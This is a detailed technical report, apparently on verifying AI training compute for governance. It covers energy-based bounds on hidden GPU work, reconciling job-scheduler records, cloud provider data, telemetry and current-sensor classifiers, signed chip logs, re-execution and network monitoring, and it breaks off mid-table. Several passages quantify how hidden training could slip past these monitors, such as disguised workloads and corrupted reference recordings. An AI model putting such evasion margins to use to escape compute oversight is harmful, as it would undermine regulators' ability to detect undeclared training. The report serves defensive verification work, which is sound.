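The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, and can calculate the most energy that honest work of that size could have used. Only a reading above that maximum is suspicious. If the declared work actually cost less, the difference could have powered something else. The most hidden work that this difference allows is:

hidden operations = (uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about the overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

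The verifier has to assume the lowest plausible cost for a hidden operation because nobody has declared what those operations were. Dividing both sides by the chip's capacity gives the limit from energy:

limit from energy = slope × declared utilization + intercept

Declared utilization is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The slope reflects uncertainty about how much energy the declared operations use, and the intercept reflects uncertainty about the overhead.

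Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

limit from time = (1 − declared utilization) × capacity ratio

The capacity ratio accounts for differences in number format. If the chip runs twice as fast in the hidden work's format as in the declared work's, the ratio is 2. Hidden work must fit within both the energy limit and the time limit, so β is the smaller of the two. More declared work increases the uncertainty about energy but leaves less time for hidden work.

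The formula assumes that the meter readings are genuine and that the declared work ran in its declared format. The second assumption needs a separate check, such as rerunning a sample of the work.

### The result for an A100

To measure how much energy hidden work would use, the researchers added more and more operations to a ten-second window and recorded how much the energy rose. 8-bit operations used the least, at 0.51 pJ each, while operations in 16-bit formats used 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The chip's overhead also varied, from 63 watts before it had loaded any program to as much as 96 watts just after heavy work. With a 5% allowance for sensor error, the uncertainty was 41.2 watts.

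These figures give a slope of (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 2.14, and an intercept of 0.26. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so the capacity ratio is 2.

| Declared utilization | Limit from energy | Limit from time | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
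| 90% | 2.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case for the verifier is a declared utilization of 42%, where the two limits meet. At that level the declared work is 131 trillion operations a second, which might need from 144 to 287 watts, a range of 143 watts. Adding the 41 watts of uncertainty about overhead brings the unexplained power to 184 watts. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that would be enough for 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden operations could use the faster 8-bit format.

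Unfortunately for a verifier, 42% is an ordinary utilization for training. The example run's 40% would give a β of about 1.12.

The formula is deliberately conservative. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be physically impossible. It also uses rated speeds. At the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, β would be 0.91. The 0.51 pJ figure is conservative too, because it comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work.

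In a real test, the researchers constructed a schedule that hid work equal to 41% of an A100's capacity without exceeding the energy limit. The most work that could be hidden is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's capacity. Energy measurements and the declared format alone are not enough to rule out large amounts of hidden work on this chip.

### Which checks help most

The most useful check is to measure how much energy the declared work uses. If the verifier runs it on the same kind of chip, most of the uncertainty about its energy disappears, and β falls from 1.16 to 0.34. But the verifier would also need to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, because it affects voltage and therefore energy use. Without it, β would stay at about 1. An antenna near the rack might pick up the clock speed, but no method is ready for use.

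The next large reduction in β comes from assuming that hidden work uses a minimum amount of energy per operation. The researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text with mostly 8-bit numbers. Each operation used at least 2.53 pJ, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. If hidden work used at least that much per operation, β would fall to 0.071. The assumption is plausible for a language model of that kind, but the verifier could not confirm it with a meter, and the researchers do not claim that all useful computation uses that much energy.

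Finally, the verifier can assume that the chip was in use for the whole period, so its overhead was never as low as that of a cold chip. This brings β to 0.059, the lowest bound reported with all the restrictions in place. Uncertainty about overhead accounts for about 70% of this bound. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly with a trusted instrument, β would be about 0.030.

Knowing that the hidden work was limited to 16-bit numbers would also help, lowering the original bound from 1.16 to 0.66. The researchers consider this limit reasonable for frontier training and say that training in 8-bit integers is not practical. However, 8-bit floating-point numbers are already common in training, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained mostly with 4-bit numbers. Its accuracy closely matched that of a model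 trained with 8-bit numbers. A verifier therefore should not assume hidden training is limited to 16-bit formats.

### A small share of a large fleet

How much computation could be hidden within a 5.9% bound depends on how many chips the bound covers. If the A100 result applied to all of the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that Google had in operation at the end of 2025, 5.9% of the fleet's capacity would equal 236,000 H100-equivalents running at full speed. The example run uses 100,000 at 40% utilization, equivalent to 40,000 at full speed, so hidden work equal to about six example runs could fit within the bound every 100 days.

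The table shows how many example runs would fit within each bound in 100 days if the 300 MW campus contained only H100s, about 273,000 of them.

| What the verifier has established | β | 100,000 H100s | 300 MW campus | 4 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy and declared format | 1.16 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 116 |
| Also the declared work's true cost | 0.34 | 0.85 | 2.3 | 34 |
| Also that hidden work is realistic | 0.071 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 7 |
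| Also that the chips were in use throughout | 0.059 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 6 |

The verifier would need a β below 0.01 to exclude even one example run across the whole fleet, and below 0.003 to exclude a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. Baker and colleagues warned that a small fraction of all AI computing could fall within a verification method's margin of error, particularly if the method relied on physical sensors.

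The bound is more useful for a single cluster. If a verifier separately metered 100,000 H100s and knew how much energy their declared work really needed, a β of 0.34 would be just enough to rule out the example run there. But the remaining uncertainty adds up across clusters. Forty clusters of this size make up the whole fleet, and if the operator could train one model across them, the numbers in the last column would apply again.

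### From one chip to a data center

These fleet figures are illustrations, because nobody has tested the method on more than one chip at a time. The researchers repeated their main measurements on three other A100s, and the results agreed to within 2–3%. They leave the bound for a whole facility as an open problem, partly because an operator can divide declared work among chips and number formats in many ways.

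Newer chips would change the assumed energy per operation. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation on an H100, about a quarter less than the A100 figure in *TokenJoule*. If a building contained both types of chip, the verifier would need to know which ones did the declared work.

The capacity ratio can also be higher than 2. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) measured 1,926 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers on a B200 and 7,700 trillion with 4-bit numbers, a ratio of 4. If nothing else changed, that would raise the worst-case β from 1.16 to 1.56. A verifier also cannot assume that every short format gets faster with each generation. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's B300 and Rubin are slower than the H100 with 8-bit integers, although they are much faster with 8-bit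 floating-point numbers.

Checking the energy use of declared work would be less reliable on a different model of chip. The β of 0.34 is based on the verifier's measurement being within 0.05 pJ per operation of the operator's true energy use. An error of 0.2 pJ would raise β to 0.54. Zand and colleagues found that even two closely related chips can differ by much more than this. The B300 used 2.3 and 3.0 times as much energy per image as the B200 for two older types of image-recognition network, but about 10% less for a transformer. The verifier would therefore need the same model of chip as the operator, and preferably the same software.

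A more accurate meter would hardly help. Parshall reports that the best billing meters are accurate to between 0.1% and 0.5%. For the example run, an error of 0.5% would be 0.55 MW, while the energy used by a declared operation can vary by a factor of two. The bound of 1.16 already assumes the meter adds no random error.

The position of the meter matters more. The researchers used the chip's built-in sensor, which the operator controls. A meter outside the server would be more trustworthy, but it would also record fans, power conversion and perhaps cooling. If this extra load varied by 2 MW in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the uncertainty about overhead would grow by 20 watts per accelerator. On an A100, that would raise the lowest bound from 0.059 to about 0.084.

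The method also uses only total energy, although changes in power over time can help show what kind of work ran. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that, on a single H200, flagged at least 99.9% of five-second recordings containing undeclared training, including disguised training. This result is much stronger than the energy bound, but it does not give the number of operations.

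Baker and colleagues also describe the option of counting the hours that each chip was active and asking the operator to account for them. Chip-hours are a coarse measure, but they are easier to count than operations, and cloud companies already bill by them. The example run takes 240 million H100-hours. If a fleet of 4 million H100s were active for 100 days and the operator could account for 95% of the time, the missing 5% would be 480 million chip-hours, enough for two example runs. The operator would have to account for more than 97.5% of the time to rule out even one.

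## What job records would show an auditor

To account for its chip-hours, an operator needs a record of what each accelerator was assigned to and for whom. Large operators already keep such records because their job schedulers assign jobs to machines. An auditor with access to these records could look up a training run by its owner and machines instead of inferring it from electricity use.

### How a scheduler handles a job

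*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg, the scheduler Google uses for its internal work. Borg manages machines in groups of typically about 10,000. Each job has a name, an owner and a priority. When a developer submits a job, Borg checks that it is within the owner's quota, which is the amount of computing the owner may use at that priority, and puts it in a queue.

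The scheduler then works through the queue from high to low priority and places each job on machines that meet its requirements. If too few machines are free, Borg can preempt lower-priority jobs, which means it stops them and returns them to the queue. A job ends when it finishes or fails, or when someone cancels it.

Borg records every job submission and later event in a database, along with detailed figures on each job's resource use. Google uses the database to charge its own teams, investigate failures and plan purchases, so it has business reasons to keep these records accurate.

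Meta's scheduler for AI training, MAST, uses a single global queue. It starts tens of thousands of training workloads a day on roughly 100,000 GPUs (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, *MAST*, 2024). Teams that have used up their quota can still submit work, but it runs at the lowest priority, and only until someone else needs the machines. MAST interrupts each workload once on average. It first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state, so that the work can resume later. One training run may therefore appear in the records as several separate periods on different machines.

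*Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft scheduler that runs both training and inference on a single worldwide pool of accelerators. The scheduler can move a running job to another region or change how many accelerators it has. The number of workers stays the same because several of the job's worker programs can take turns on one accelerator, so an auditor who multiplied workers by hours would get the wrong total. But Microsoft charges users for what they actually use, so it has to track each job's accelerator use.

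### What the records contain

Several organizations have published samples of their job records, called traces, for research. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) analyzes Google's trace of 96,400 machines in May 2019. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) uses a trace of GPU jobs that the Chinese cloud company Alibaba released in 2026. The *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) covers a year of jobs at a French research center.

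| Field | Where it exists | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Google, Meta, IN2P3 | Add up the jobs of one team or customer |
| Priority | Google, Meta, Alibaba | See which jobs could displace others |
| Machine | Google, Alibaba, IN2P3 | Match a job to a building and its power meter |
| Start and end | Google, IN2P3 | Calculate the hours used |
| Accelerator type and number | Alibaba | Look up the peak speed |
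| Parent job | Google | Link jobs that work together |
| Type of job and model | Alibaba | Separate training from inference |

An auditor would need the original, unmasked job records, because the public versions leave out some of what they would most want to know. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) notes that both Google and Alibaba masked user and job names in the traces it used. Google Research's *Yet More Google Compute Cluster Trace Data* says the 2019 trace has no information about end users or their data.

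Even the original records may not identify the model. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes an attempt to study language-model serving using records of 500,000 jobs on a shared cluster. The scheduler, Slurm, recorded how busy the hardware was and how each job ended, but not which model ran or in what number format. The researchers could identify only 903 jobs as likely to involve vLLM, a common program for serving language models. They could have learned more from users' job scripts but, for privacy reasons, chose not to read them.

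In Alibaba's trace, the job identifier is empty in 89% of the records that Zhang and Liao used. An auditor trying to find all the work behind one model would have to link most of those records another way.

### From hours to training computation

With the right records, the calculation for a single job is simple:

computation = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

For the example run's 240 million accelerator-hours, this gives 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The scheduler's records give the hours and usually the type of accelerator. Utilization has to come from telemetry or the developer's logs.

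*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a theoretical estimate of compute, which assumes a utilization, from an empirical one, which uses measurements. The theoretical estimate can be enough to show that a small customer stayed below a regulatory threshold. Even at full utilization, a customer with 10,000 H100s for 100 days could do only 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. With 8-bit numbers the maximum would be twice as high and exceed the threshold, so the auditor would also need to know the number format or the real utilization.

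Deciding which jobs to add up is harder. Counting only those that finished normally would be a serious mistake, because a canceled job can be a successful training run. *SAKURAONE* (2026) analyzes the records of a cluster that one organization used to develop a Japanese medical language model. Jobs that users canceled took up 73.5% of the GPU time, and jobs that failed took up only 0.3%. The canceled share was high partly because developers often do not know in advance how many training steps they need, so they may start a long job and stop it when they have seen enough.

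Efficiency reports can also leave out real computation. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google measures the productive time of its TPUs. If a job fails, the work it did since its last checkpoint does not count as productive. That makes sense for measuring progress, but the chips still did those operations, so an auditor should start from the hours assigned to the job, not the productive hours.

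A developer's own figure may also be too low because it leaves out repeated calculations. Chips often repeat some calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP for which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The auditor has to know whether the developer's figure includes the repeated calculations, because otherwise the difference could leave room for other work.

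Developing a model also takes computation outside the main run. Developers usually improve a trained model with reinforcement learning, and may use other models to generate synthetic data to train it on. The table shows what this computation could look like for a hypothetical model smaller than the one in the example run. It assumes lower utilization in the last two rows because generating text often leaves the arithmetic units idle while data moves from memory.

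| Work | H100-hours | Utilization | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 50 million | 40% | 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Failed attempts and repeated work | 5 million | 40% | 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 million | 20% | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Synthetic data | 15 million | 20% | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total | 90 million | | 10.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The main run is well below 10^26 FLOP, but the total is slightly above it. Laws may differ on which of these rows count, so an auditor should keep them separate.

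An auditor could probably link the rows to one model most easily through checkpoints. The reinforcement learning job has to load the model that the main run saved, and a restarted job has to load the checkpoint from before the failure. Synthetic data is harder to assign to one model because a developer may use it to train several.

An auditor can focus on the few largest jobs. In Google's 2019 trace, the largest 1% of jobs used over 99% of the resources. At Meta, 99% of GPU workloads used no more than 128 GPUs, while the largest used tens of thousands. The auditor should still add up each owner's smaller jobs, because together they can amount to a large run.

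### Reconciling a whole fleet

Adding up recorded jobs reveals nothing about work that is missing from the records. To look for that, an auditor can compare the total with the number of hours the fleet could have worked:

installed accelerators × hours = recorded jobs + idle time + repairs + unexplained remainder

According to Scher and Thiergart, the aim is to show that too few unverified accelerator-hours remain for a violation. Google's roughly 4 million H100-equivalents would provide 9.6 billion accelerator-hours in 100 days, and the example run would use 2.5% of them. The table shows what a reconciliation might look like. Every figure in it except the total is invented.

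| Category | Accelerator-hours | Share | Equivalent in example runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded jobs | 9,120 million | 95% | 38 |
| Idle | 240 million | 2.5% | 1 |
| Under repair | 144 million | 1.5% | 0.6 |
| Unexplained | 96 million | 1% | 0.4 |
| Total | 9,600 million | 100% | 40 |

The unexplained hours are too few for the example run, but they would be enough for a run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilization, and a run of that size is above California's threshold. To rule out any run over the threshold, the operator would have to bring the unexplained share below about 0.7%. The auditor should also reconcile each type of chip separately, because newer chips do more computation per hour. Meta estimates that one GB200 does the work of 2.4 H100s, and at that ratio the example run would need only 100 million GB200-hours.

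The idle hours need checking too, since the example run would fit into them exactly. If 100,000 H100s listed as idle were training, electricity readings would show their buildings drawing about 85 MW more than the records implied. This is a much clearer sign than the 22 MW rise when chips switch from serving to training.

Some operators come close to the precision a reconciliation needs. Choudhury and colleagues report that MAST assigned 98% of its available GPU-hours to workloads. Wongpanich and colleagues report over 95% on a similar measure for Google's TPUs. On a fleet the size of Google's, an unassigned 2% would be 192 million hours, slightly less than the example run needs.

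However, MAST's 98% covers only the machines that another system has set aside for AI training. Meta uses different schedulers for databases, data analysis and other services. An auditor would have to combine the records from all the schedulers and check that they include every accelerator.

Alibaba's trace shows how much GPU time partial records can leave unexplained. Zhang and Liao count about 255 million GPU-hours of demand in the job table and 588 million that the machines could have supplied. The job table omits 347 of the machines. The difference of 333 million GPU-hours is more than the example run takes, though the GPUs are of several types and may be slower than H100s. Much of that time may have been idle, but an auditor could not confirm this from the job table alone.

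Job records may also include hours when the assigned GPUs computed nothing. In 52.7% of the 40 million records that Zhang and Liao studied, the job received GPUs but never became ready to run. An auditor would need telemetry to confirm that those GPUs were idle.

The pattern of the missing hours matters as well as their number, because a large training run needs many connected accelerators at the same time. At Meta, part of the unassigned 2% is time spent preempting one job and starting another, which can take ten minutes or more for a very large language-model job. Short gaps like these, scattered over thousands of machines, would be nearly useless for training. A block of 100,000 neighboring accelerators with no recorded work for weeks would be far more suspicious, even if the total hours were the same.

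### Accelerators that are missing from the inventory

A training run can stay hidden even when the reconciliation balances. The operator may have left some accelerators off the list, which is a failure of completeness, or described a training job as inference, which is a failure of correctness. An auditor needs different evidence to detect each.

To check that the scheduler's list of machines is complete, the auditor can compare it with purchase and delivery records. Meta says its planners order racks, receive them, bring them online as demand requires, and then start metering their use. Any accelerators that Meta had received but that never appeared in a scheduler would need an explanation, though they might just be waiting for power or network equipment.

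Electricity offers a second check that does not depend on the inventory. Parshall proposes an energy balance, which uses the fact that the power flowing through a meter must equal the total flowing through all the meters below it, apart from losses. For a campus, this means:

grid supply + on-site generation = declared halls + cooling and other overhead + losses + remainder

A training run in an undeclared hall on the 300 MW campus would show up in the remainder. The whole example run would leave 110 MW unexplained, and one fifth of it would leave 22 MW. If the meters on both sides of the equation could be off by 0.5%, the two totals might differ by up to 3 MW, enough to power about 2,700 H100s.

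Parshall compared two meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology and found that they agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, although each had a rated accuracy of only 0.5%. Readings from a campus with hundreds of meters and many cooling systems would probably not balance as closely.

Utilities have found stolen power with this method. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. The utility BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate the sites, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

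An energy balance cannot detect training inside a declared hall, because that hall's meter already includes the load. Parshall suggests combining the balance with power monitoring inside declared data centers, but leaves this for future work. Job records could fill part of the gap by showing what each hall's accelerators were doing, if the auditor had some protection against false entries.

### What cloud providers already know

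Many developers rent their accelerators, so the job records may belong to a cloud provider that isn't involved in the training. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them to learn what information they already collect.

| Information | Examples | Did providers have it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details | Yes |
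| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between servers | Yes |
| Server | Accelerator utilization, memory traffic | Some did |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No |

Billing records are the most dependable because a customer can hardly alter them, and they are enough for a theoretical estimate of computation. Network records can show whether two servers were able to exchange data, and so whether they could have worked on the same model. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which could help show whether machines elsewhere took part.

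A provider would have to interpret the cluster and server readings to distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but warn that researchers had tested such methods on few kinds of hardware and mostly on jobs they ran themselves. They add that a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

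Kimpson's results on a single H200 suggest that classification has improved since then. Alibaba's trace shows that a large operator can label its jobs by type and model, but the Slurm records in *OmniPilot* show that not all job records have these labels.

Heim and colleagues' main example of how providers might report large training runs was a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Developers have also begun to rent whole data centers, as Anthropic did in Memphis, which makes a provider's ordinary billing records less informative.

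### Who holds the record of a run

How much a provider's records reveal depends on who is training the model and whose scheduler assigns the work.

| Case | What the provider's records show | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A customer rents servers as needed | Customer, hardware and hours for each server | The purpose of the work, from the customer |
| The provider trains its own model | Every job, its owner and its machines | Evidence from outside the company |
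| A customer reserves a cluster and runs its own scheduler | One long reservation, plus power and network readings | The customer's job records |

In the first case, the provider can check the developer's claims. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask any customer with enough hardware for frontier training to declare what the hardware is for, then compare the declaration with its own readings. Few customers rent that much, so the provider could look into doubtful cases individually. It would still see only the part of a run that took place on its own machines.

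The records are most complete when Google or Meta trains its own model. Google's staff can search Borg's database with ordinary queries, so they could probably find any large training run on the company's internal machines easily. But no separate company has an interest in checking the result. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules for compute providers by calling its use internal.

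The provider knows least when a customer reserves a whole cluster. If a developer reserves 100,000 H100s for a year and divides them among its own jobs, the provider's bill may have a single line for 876 million accelerator-hours. The example run would take 27% of those hours, but the bill would be the same if the developer had only served users or left the machines idle.

Reservations can obscure the work even within one company. Borg lets teams reserve resources and run jobs inside the reservation. The resources stay assigned to the team even when it isn't using them. Tirmazi and colleagues found that reservations made up 20% of the processor capacity Borg assigned in 2019. An earlier Google trace, from 2011, listed them as if they were jobs.

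A provider could therefore account for every hour of a reserved cluster without knowing what work was done there. The auditor would also have to reconcile the bill with the developer's records, checking that jobs, idle time and repairs add up to the 876 million hours billed. The provider's power and network readings could help test the developer's account. This gives the auditor an advantage over cases where a provider trains its own model, because two companies hold the evidence instead of one.

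## How an auditor can check that the records are true

The operator writes the job records, so it could falsify them. If it recorded the example run as 100 days of serving users, the accelerator-hours would still add up. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the operator can't easily alter. The table lists the main options, starting with those closest to the chip.

| Check | What it takes in | What the auditor learns | What the auditor has to trust | Readiness |
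|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry classifier | The chip's own readings of power, temperature and memory use | Whether the chip is probably training | The readings and the software that sends them | Works now with an honest operator |
| Current sensor | The current in the chip's power cables | Whether the chip is training, or doing only its declared work | The sensor and its reference recordings | Tested on one GPU |
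| Signed logs | Fingerprints of the chip's memory | Which model the chip held at random moments | The chip's firmware | Needs research and perhaps new chips |
| Re-execution | Code, data and intermediate results | Whether the declared work gives the recorded result | A separate computing cluster | Needs research |
| Network monitor | Data entering and leaving the site | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | That data has no other way out | Design only |
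| Inspections and interviews | Serial numbers, camera footage, staff accounts | Whether chips and people match the records | The inspectors and the staff | Available now |

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how ready they are for use. Billing records and physical inspections are ready, while proof of training and on-chip counting of operations still need research. The mechanisms that would help most in verifying a treaty are the least ready.

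### Classifying work from telemetry

The cheapest check uses readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of those runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

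The researchers then built a classifier that uses 30 seconds of readings to estimate the probability that a GPU is training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time, identifying 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of other work as training. When the researchers left one type of GPU out of the examples it learned from, it still classified at least 99% of the work on that type correctly.

A false-positive rate of 3.1% would produce many wrong flags in a large fleet, because most of the chips would not be part of a hidden run. Suppose a fleet has 4 million chips, of which 100,000 are doing the example run and 3.9 million are doing work other than training. One pass of the classifier would correctly flag about 99,000 chips and wrongly flag about 119,000, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

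The auditor can do much better by combining readings over time and across the chips in a job. A day has 2,880 periods of 30 seconds. If the errors were random, the classifier would wrongly flag a chip that served users all day about 88 times, and correctly flag a chip that trained all day about 2,850 times. In a single period, it would flag about 31 chips in a 1,000-chip job if the job was inference and 989 if it was training.

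But the classifier's errors are probably correlated. If it mistakes one kind of inference for training, it may make the same mistake all day and on every chip that runs the job. More readings would then only make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer. A real fleet also does plenty of legitimate training, so the auditor should look for jobs that the classifier flags as training but the operator recorded as something else.

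Detection fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads when the classifier had no examples of that disguise. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs together. This setup is closer to frontier training, but the tests used at most eight GPUs.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider checking its customers can mostly rely on that, because customers don't control the host machine. But when an outside auditor checks an operator, the operator controls the machine. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that an auditor would need readings that the operator cannot alter, a signature that ties them to a particular chip, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

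### Sensors outside the chip

An auditor can avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching a sensor outside the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test of this method using a current probe clamped around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. The test produced 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognize at the point in each step when the chip updates the model's parameters.

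Detection of unfamiliar disguises ranged from 48% to 100%, or at least 98% with an additional rule, and the disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

The detector that Kimpson tested on an H200 learns only what the declared work looks like, in this case reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. It flags anything else, so the auditor doesn't need examples of hidden training. In a test with 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, it found all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

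This method depends on complete reference recordings. When Kimpson left out idle time, the detector stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an auditor would notice. A different gap made it miss all 188 episodes without a single alarm. An auditor can expose that failure by running some training openly and checking whether the detector flags it. The working detector flagged all of this training, while the faulty one flagged only 0.17%. Corrupted recordings can still pass this test, so the auditor has to supervise the recording closely.

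Both methods are far from ready for use on a fleet. Each study used a single GPU, and Kimpson's test model had only 168 million parameters. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. Probes on that many GPUs would also produce about 40 gigabytes of data a second at Kimpson's sampling rate, so the analysis would have to happen on site.

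Simpler sensors might be enough. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy with 256 times fewer readings. Baker and colleagues suggest one sensor per rack if the auditor can accept larger errors.

### Signed logs and Shavit's proposal

A sensor may reveal that a chip is training, but not which model it is training or how much computation the model has received. Much of the current work on checking these two facts goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The paper builds on proof-of-learning, a technique for showing that a model came from a particular training process.

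In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware pauses the work at random moments and saves the part of the model in the chip's memory. It also computes a hash of this saved copy, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce, and stores the hash where the operator cannot change it. The developer separately keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

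Later, an inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the operator must supply a transcript of the training that produced it. The inspector and the operator then repeat parts of that training on computers they both trust. If the operator had hidden a run, its chips would hold hashes that it could not account for with a true transcript of permitted work.

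The inspector needs to check only a small sample of chips. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so after 30 days about 95% of the chips in a run would have at least one. If the example run used 2.5% of a fleet, inspecting 125 random chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one snapshot from the run. Shavit also estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

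Baker and colleagues describe a related option, in which the chip signs a certificate stating which code and data produced each result. The chip also counts its certificates, so the auditor would notice if the operator deleted one.

Both designs depend on the security of a chip that the operator physically holds, and the security record of such chips is mixed so far. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. If a flaw is in the hardware itself, the operator might have to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that such chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

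### Repeating part of the work

Re-execution can also start from ordinary records, without logs from the chip. Baker and colleagues outline a version in which the auditor picks random segments of a declared job and repeats them on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help secure. The auditor supplies and runs the machines, while the operator controls what information leaves the building. A segment of a training job runs from one saved checkpoint to the next, and a segment of an inference job is a sample of prompts and answers. An operator that had recorded training as inference would therefore have to produce prompts and answers that account for the computation it used for training.

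Repeating 0.1% of the example run would take 240,000 H100-hours, the equivalent of 100 H100s running for 100 days. The cluster would need more than 100 H100s, though, because a model with 6 trillion parameters takes up 12 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, and 100 H100s have only 8 terabytes of memory in total.

Repeating a calculation may not give exactly the recorded result even if the operator is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of the steps can change how the rounding errors add up. For inference, Baker and colleagues list ways to remove this variation, such as fixing the random choices and using whole numbers. For training, the auditor has to allow some difference. In some experiments, the random variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of a false record. But nobody has shown which tests would rule out every convincing fake.

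A matching result also doesn't prove that the work took as many hours as the operator recorded. To check this, the auditor can estimate how long an efficient operator would have needed:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilization)

The example run took 240 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. If the auditor believes 50% was achievable, the run should have taken only 192 million hours, and the operator has to explain the other 48 million. An honest but inefficient operator could fail this test, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor help such operators become more efficient.

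### Monitoring the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that sits on every connection between a data center and the outside world. The device hashes all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator stores the data. The auditor can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation to check whether it explains the data.

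The device is designed so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the fiber, so the operator can confirm that only the hashes reach the auditor. The researchers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

This would make it hard to get a model trained in an undeclared run out of the data center, or to serve customers with it, though it would not directly stop the run itself. The device would have to cover every connection, and someone would have to inspect the site to confirm that it does.

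Monitoring traffic between the accelerators would give more direct evidence, but there is far more of that traffic to record. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single link between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the monitor could keep only a random sample.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead. An operator could divide its accelerators into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections would carry the text users send and receive, but not the updates that accelerators exchange in ordinary training. An auditor could check this with inspections and cameras, without seeing any code. The example run would need 782 groups. But training methods that communicate less often keep weakening this check, and the limits would also restrict legitimate services that handle images or video.

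### How many records to check

Since an auditor can't repeat all the work, the practical question is how many random checks are enough. If a share q of the records is false and each check is reliable, the chance that n checks find at least one false record is:

chance = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| False share of the records | Checks for a 95% chance | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | |
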